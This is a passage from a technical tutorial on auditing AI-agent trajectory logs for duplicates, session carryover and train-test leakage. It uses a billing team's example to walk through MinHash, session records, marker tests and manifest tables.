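The billing agent's calls in the first section were search, open, edit, test, edit. Suppose another log has search, open, edit, test, commit. Each sequence contains four pairs of neighbouring calls. The two sequences share three pairs and have five different pairs in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

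*MinHash* estimates this number from a short summary of each log. A hash function gives every pair an effectively random value, and the program keeps only the smallest value for each log. The table shows this for five hash functions.

| Pair of calls | In which log | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search, open | both | 61 | 22 | 40 | 83 | 57 |
| open, edit | both | 17 | 70 | 31 | 46 | 12 |
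| edit, test | both | 48 | 13 | 66 | 90 | 74 |
| test, edit | A only | 35 | 54 | 78 | 5 | 29 |
| test, commit | B only | 9 | 88 | 52 | 67 | 63 |
| Smallest in A | | 17 | 13 | 31 | 5 | 12 |
| Smallest in B | | 9 | 13 | 31 | 46 | 12 |

The smallest numbers agree for functions 2, 3 and 5, which gives an estimate of 3/5. This works because the smallest of the five numbers is equally likely to belong to any pair, and the two logs agree exactly when it belongs to one of the three shared pairs. (The estimate rarely comes out exactly right with only five functions.)

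To avoid comparing every summary with every other, programs use *locality-sensitive hashing*. It divides each summary into bands and compares two logs only if they agree on every number in at least one band. With 64 numbers in 8 bands of 8, the probability that two logs of similarity s become candidates is

1 − (1 − s⁸)⁸.

This is 99% for a similarity of 0.9 and 13% for 0.6. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a developer cleaned its training data, warns that the method can miss some pairs above the threshold. The developer checks the candidate pairs exactly, which removes false matches but cannot recover missed pairs. The billing team doesn't need the shortcut, because a few hundred files give only tens of thousands of pairs and a computer can compare them all directly.

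Published thresholds are hard to transfer. The Beam developers use 0.95 on runs of seven characters, while *Harness-1* (2026), a system for search agents, uses 0.85 on runs of five words. A 100-word log contains 96 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, which lowers the similarity to 91/101, or 0.90. Changing two words far apart lowers it to 86/106, or 0.81, which is below the *Harness-1* threshold. Dates and identifiers can cause such differences between otherwise identical logs, so it is better to strip them before comparing.

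Harness-1 also has a fallback that hashes only the first 4,000 characters of the cleaned text. That may suit the short passages it compares, but many agent logs open with the same long instructions, so the fallback could mark different logs as duplicates.

Word overlap misses paraphrases, so *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, also compares embeddings, which can reflect meaning as well as wording. For trajectories, comparing the tool calls may be enough. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a memory system for agents that use websites, used a language model to rewrite the reasoning in more than 15,000 recorded trajectories and left the actions unchanged. Comparing the actions would match each original to its rewritten version, even where comparing the reasoning might not.

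A search for similar text is also a poor test for a shared source. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), none of the 110 test questions reached a similarity of 0.8 with any training question or subtitle passage, although the test and training material covered the same 12 topics. The result rules out copied questions but doesn't show how an agent would do on a new topic.

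### Session records

In check 5, the team determines whether flagged matches record the same episode. It looks up each log's session, start time, seed, process number and token counts in records that the agent's logging program did not write, such as the operating system's process list or the model provider's bill. Two files with the same start time, process number and seed probably record the same episode. If the files came from processes that ran on different days with different seeds, they record separate episodes, and the team keeps both even if the text is identical.

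The same records can reveal wrong identifiers. If one process appears under two session names, a reconnection may have renamed the session partway through. Identical token counts across supposedly different sessions are another warning sign, and they led Bob to the faulty paths described earlier. They aren't proof, because two runs of a short, highly repetitive task can use the same number of tokens. The team should check whether the session records also point to the same file.

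Check 5 misses errors that leave the records consistent, such as a script copying the wrong seed into both the log and the process record. It also doesn't detect carryover, because separate processes can still share a database.

### Comparing the sets

Check 6 lists the members of each set at every level and looks for any that appear in more than one set. *ContractRL* (2026) trains a program to repair faulty tool calls. It compares its training data with a 64-case test file by case identifier, input, correct answer, data format, sequence of repairs and other properties, and reports no overlap at any level. Checking only the identifiers would be much weaker, as AgentDrift's shared worlds showed.

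A check for overlap can pass falsely when a field is empty. If nobody recorded which customer each trajectory concerned, the sets of customer names are empty and the check finds no overlap. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* deals with this by marking each data set as leaking, clean or unknown. A team should count the missing values before it reports zero overlap.

The check also has to cover derived copies. Several trajectories may branch from one saved state and so share their first steps. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), a study of image-generating agents, keeps all trajectories for the same prompt in one set. It counts an identical copied beginning only once, but keeps the different actions that agents took from the same state. Cached features, rewritten logs and training examples cut from a longer trajectory also belong in the same set as their source.

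Some overlap is intentional. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict what a web page will do, lists a 300-row set as a declared subset of its 3,000-row test set. This overlap is acceptable because it is declared, but it would be a mistake to report the two results as independent confirmations.

### Identity alone

Check 7 looks for shortcuts that the lists don't cover. Its predictor works like the lookup on AgentDrift's worlds, but it can use any name, such as a session, container or customer name.

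Suppose the billing team predicts each episode's outcome as the most common outcome among the other four episodes in its session, or success if they tie. With the distribution of successes given earlier, this is right for 262 of 300 episodes, or 87%, compared with 80% for always predicting success. It identifies 30 of the 60 failures and raises false alarms on 8 of the 240 successes, which would meet the team's 5% limit without using anything the agent did. If the data are split by session, the training set has no episodes from the test sessions, so this method always predicts success and is right 80% of the time.

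The team should also train and test its real detector under several splits. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) does this for models that predict how long lines of code survive, after an early model scored so well that its developers did not believe the result. The models ranked two lines correctly with a score of 0.83 when the lines were split by file, about 0.75 when they were split by commit (a batch of changes saved together), and 0.72 when the test data came from a later period. Guessing would score 0.5. Lines from the same commit tend to survive for similar lengths of time, and splitting by file puts them in both the training and test sets.

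A steep fall of this kind is a warning sign, but some of it may have another cause. The split by repository gave the lowest scores in that study, but it measures how well a model transfers to unfamiliar projects. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models for small drones, tests only whether access to the same recording changes the score when the claim is about new flights. It does not call every random split invalid.

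Known overlap may also turn out to be harmless. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of the test cases shared a rule with the training data. The detector scored 0.956 with those cases and 0.962 without them (0.5 would be guessing). In one legal domain, the score fell from 0.909 to 0.731 when they were removed, but only 31 of 200 cases were left. By a standard approximation, a score based on so few cases has a standard error of about 0.09. This was also the only clear fall among 19 domains, so it may well be due to chance, though 31 cases are too few to rule out leakage in that domain.

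### Testing the audit itself

A clean audit result means little if the audit could not have detected the fault. In one common test, the team shuffles the outcome labels, retrains the detector and checks that it does no better than guessing. *MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for a learning system, prescribes a shuffle that keeps related records together. This matters for copies, because if both copies of a log receive the same wrong label, a detector that memorised one will predict that label for the other, and the high score reveals the leak. If the team shuffles every file separately, the copies usually get unrelated labels, which hides the leak.

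Even a careful shuffle test can miss some leaks. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leakage, ran its test on simulated data with several known faults. The test detected some of them in nearly every run, but it detected *look-ahead leakage*, in which a model receives information from the future, in only 2% to 4% of runs. A test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about as often on data with no fault.

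*Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) criticises an evaluation that reported a pass without testing whether its measures could detect a known leak. The billing team can avoid this mistake by copying ten training logs, with new names and dates, into a duplicate of the test set and running the whole audit on it. If the audit finds only six of the ten, the team knows not to rely on a clean result.

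### Markers and changes of order

Check 8 requires new sessions, so a team should run it before collecting its main data and again whenever the setup changes. A team that has only old logs can't run it.

LatticeFlow's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)*, a test from a company that sells evaluation software, covers memory and files separately. For memory, a user tells the agent a random secret in session A and asks about it in session B. A language model then judges whether the reply shows any knowledge of the secret. For files, the procedure is:

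1. Generate a random marker.
2. In session A, ask the agent to write the marker to a known file, and confirm from the tool's output that it did.
3. In session B, ask for the contents of that file.
4. Search every tool result in session B for the marker.

Step 2 is essential because a marker that was never written cannot turn up later. Step 4 is more reliable than the agent's own account. In one of LatticeFlow's examples, the agent replies in the memory test that it has no access to previous conversations, but in the file test a read command returns the marker from the earlier session.

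The test misses leaks through any route without a marker, so a team should add markers to version history, shared services and account-level settings, and have session B look in each. The team should also repeat the test. If it runs 60 pairs of sessions and no marker crosses in any pair, the formula for rare events gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on the share of pairs with a leak, compared with 95% after a single clean pair.

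Changing the order of sessions can reveal carryover through routes that nobody thought of. Casheekar and Tangirala take the idea from software testing, where a result that depends on the order of the tests can reveal shared state. Their replay had no carryover once they reversed the order. But real agents' results vary by chance, so the check needs many runs. If a team runs a task 30 times before another task and 30 times after it, and the success rate is 80%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The team would probably miss an effect of 5 points. The check also misses effects that are the same in both orders.

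### The audit of the 400 paths

The counts below are invented, but they show how the billing team gets from 400 paths to a usable split.

| After check | Paths or files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | Every path counted once |
| 1. Real files | 360 | 40 repeated paths and aliases removed |
| 2. Content hash | 325 | 35 exact copies removed |
| 3. Stripped hash | 325 | 30 pairs flagged |
| 4. Similarity | 325 | 12 more pairs flagged |
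| 5. Session records | 300 | 25 flagged pairs are copies; 17 are separate episodes |
| 6. Overlap of sets | 300 | No session in more than one set |
| 7. Identity lookup | 300 | 80% accuracy, the same as always predicting success |
| 8. Markers | 300 | No marker crosses in 60 new pairs of sessions |

If the team had deleted every flagged match, it would have lost 17 real episodes. In check 5, the team also found 63 session names for the 300 trajectories. Three sessions lost their connection and continued under a second name, so the correct number of sessions is 60.

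The team then assigns 20 sessions, or 100 trajectories, to each set. An even division would leave the calibration set one short of the 19 sessions with a success that it needs. The team can solve this without collecting more data:

| Set | Sessions with a success | Sessions without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Calibration | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Test | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The team randomly assigns the sessions in each column to the three sets. It calibrates on one randomly chosen success from each of the 19 sessions, and compares candidate detectors by cross-validation inside the training set. Ticket templates still recur across the three sets, which is acceptable because the team claims only that the detector works on new sessions with familiar kinds of ticket.

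### Programs that refuse to continue

It is safer to build the check into a step that the team can't skip, because warnings are easy to ignore and people may forget to run a separate check. In Bob's project, an alert program had produced nothing for 25 days because nobody was running it.

Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, describes training data made from the logs of coding agents. The export program builds a training package only if a frozen list of held-out task instances is present. The final export contains 501 training instances, none of them on the list. Filtering for one type of training data also removed 764 duplicates and 19 examples that came from held-out instances. Because the safeguard works by instance, two instances from the same code repository may still be split between the training and held-out sets.

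*FocusMem* excludes a trajectory if it shares a task identifier, annotated instance or task template with a test task. For example, "Refund order 118 for Maria" and "Refund order 204 for Ahmed" share a template. Zhang and colleagues apply these checks when they build the training set and again whenever the agent retrieves a trajectory from its memory bank of 25,737. Without the checks at retrieval, the agent could look up a solution to the task it is attempting.

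These keys would miss "Give Maria her money back for order 118" if it had a new identifier. Such rewording is a concern here because some of the training trajectories come from MolmoWeb, an open collection whose tasks are based on two of the test benchmarks. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* groups reworded versions of a problem together. Its developers verify that training and evaluation share no group, and they freeze the evaluation set before training starts.

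Some data loaders reject repeated episode identifiers. In *Offline Evaluation from json*, a question on the forum of the machine-learning software Ray, a user reports an error because identifier 1000 has already appeared. The user says that identifiers repeat only within a trajectory. If so, the loader may have treated parts of one episode as separate episodes. The remedy is to correct the format, because giving each part a new identifier would remove the error but inflate the sample.

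### The manifest

Most of these checks depend on information that is hard to recover later. A *manifest* is a table with one row per trajectory, which the team fills in as it collects the data. This is the row for the third episode of session 12:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Path | logs/s12-e3.json | Finds the file |
| Content hash | 7c1e… | Reveals copies and later changes |
| Session | s12 | Groups episodes for splits and error bars |
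| Template | wrong-total | Shows which tasks are new |
| Seed | 48213 | Separates exact reruns from new attempts |
| Set | Calibration | Makes overlap easy to check |
| Time of assignment | 2 October, 09:14 | Shows whether the split came before the results |

Teams with several customers or simulated worlds need a column identifying the customer or world, and derived files need the hash of their source. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, describes keeping such a record with every trajectory from its command-line tasks, so that others can trace the task, the collection method and the outcome. Its developers removed duplicates separately for each of two collection methods, so the same task can appear in both. Keeping those trajectories together requires a record of the task.

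The team can hash the finished manifest and give the hash to someone outside the project before training begins, so that anyone can later confirm that no row has changed. A hash can't show that the rows were right to begin with, so the team should also compare a random sample with the process records. Hashes also help when the logs are private. Wei publishes hashes and instance identifiers for trajectories that cannot be released.

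### What to do after a finding

The repair depends on where the fault lies and on what the team has already done with the data.

| Finding | What to recompute | Can the test set stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies within one set | Counts, rates and error bars; the threshold too if the copies were in the calibration set | Yes |
| Copies or sessions shared by training and test sets | Remove them from training, retrain, recalibrate and test again | Yes, if test results have not guided development |
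| Copies or sessions shared by calibration and test sets | Remove them from calibration, reset the threshold and test again | Yes, on the same condition |
| Carryover between sessions | Treat linked sessions as one group, or run them again | Only if no link crosses into another set |
| Development guided by test results | Collect new test data and test the frozen detector | No |

Removing the shared items from the training set is usually better than removing them from the test set, because it keeps the test set representative. If retraining is too expensive, the team can remove the shared items from the test set and report the removal. The remaining test cases may then be harder or easier on average than the original set, since the shared items were probably not a random sample.

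For the 400 paths, the success rate stays at 80%, but the team has to correct the standard error from 2.0 to 4.0 points and recompute every comparison that used the old figure. If the validation data had contained copies, the team would also have to choose the detector again, because another candidate might score best.

*MMLA* prescribes rebuilding the split when related records appear in more than one set, and restarting the final evaluation when someone has tuned the system on the final data. Deleting a file can't undo tuning, so the billing team would have to freeze its detector and run perhaps 20 new sessions. Shuffling the same 60 sessions into three new sets would not help, because the team has already used every one to build, calibrate or adjust the detector.
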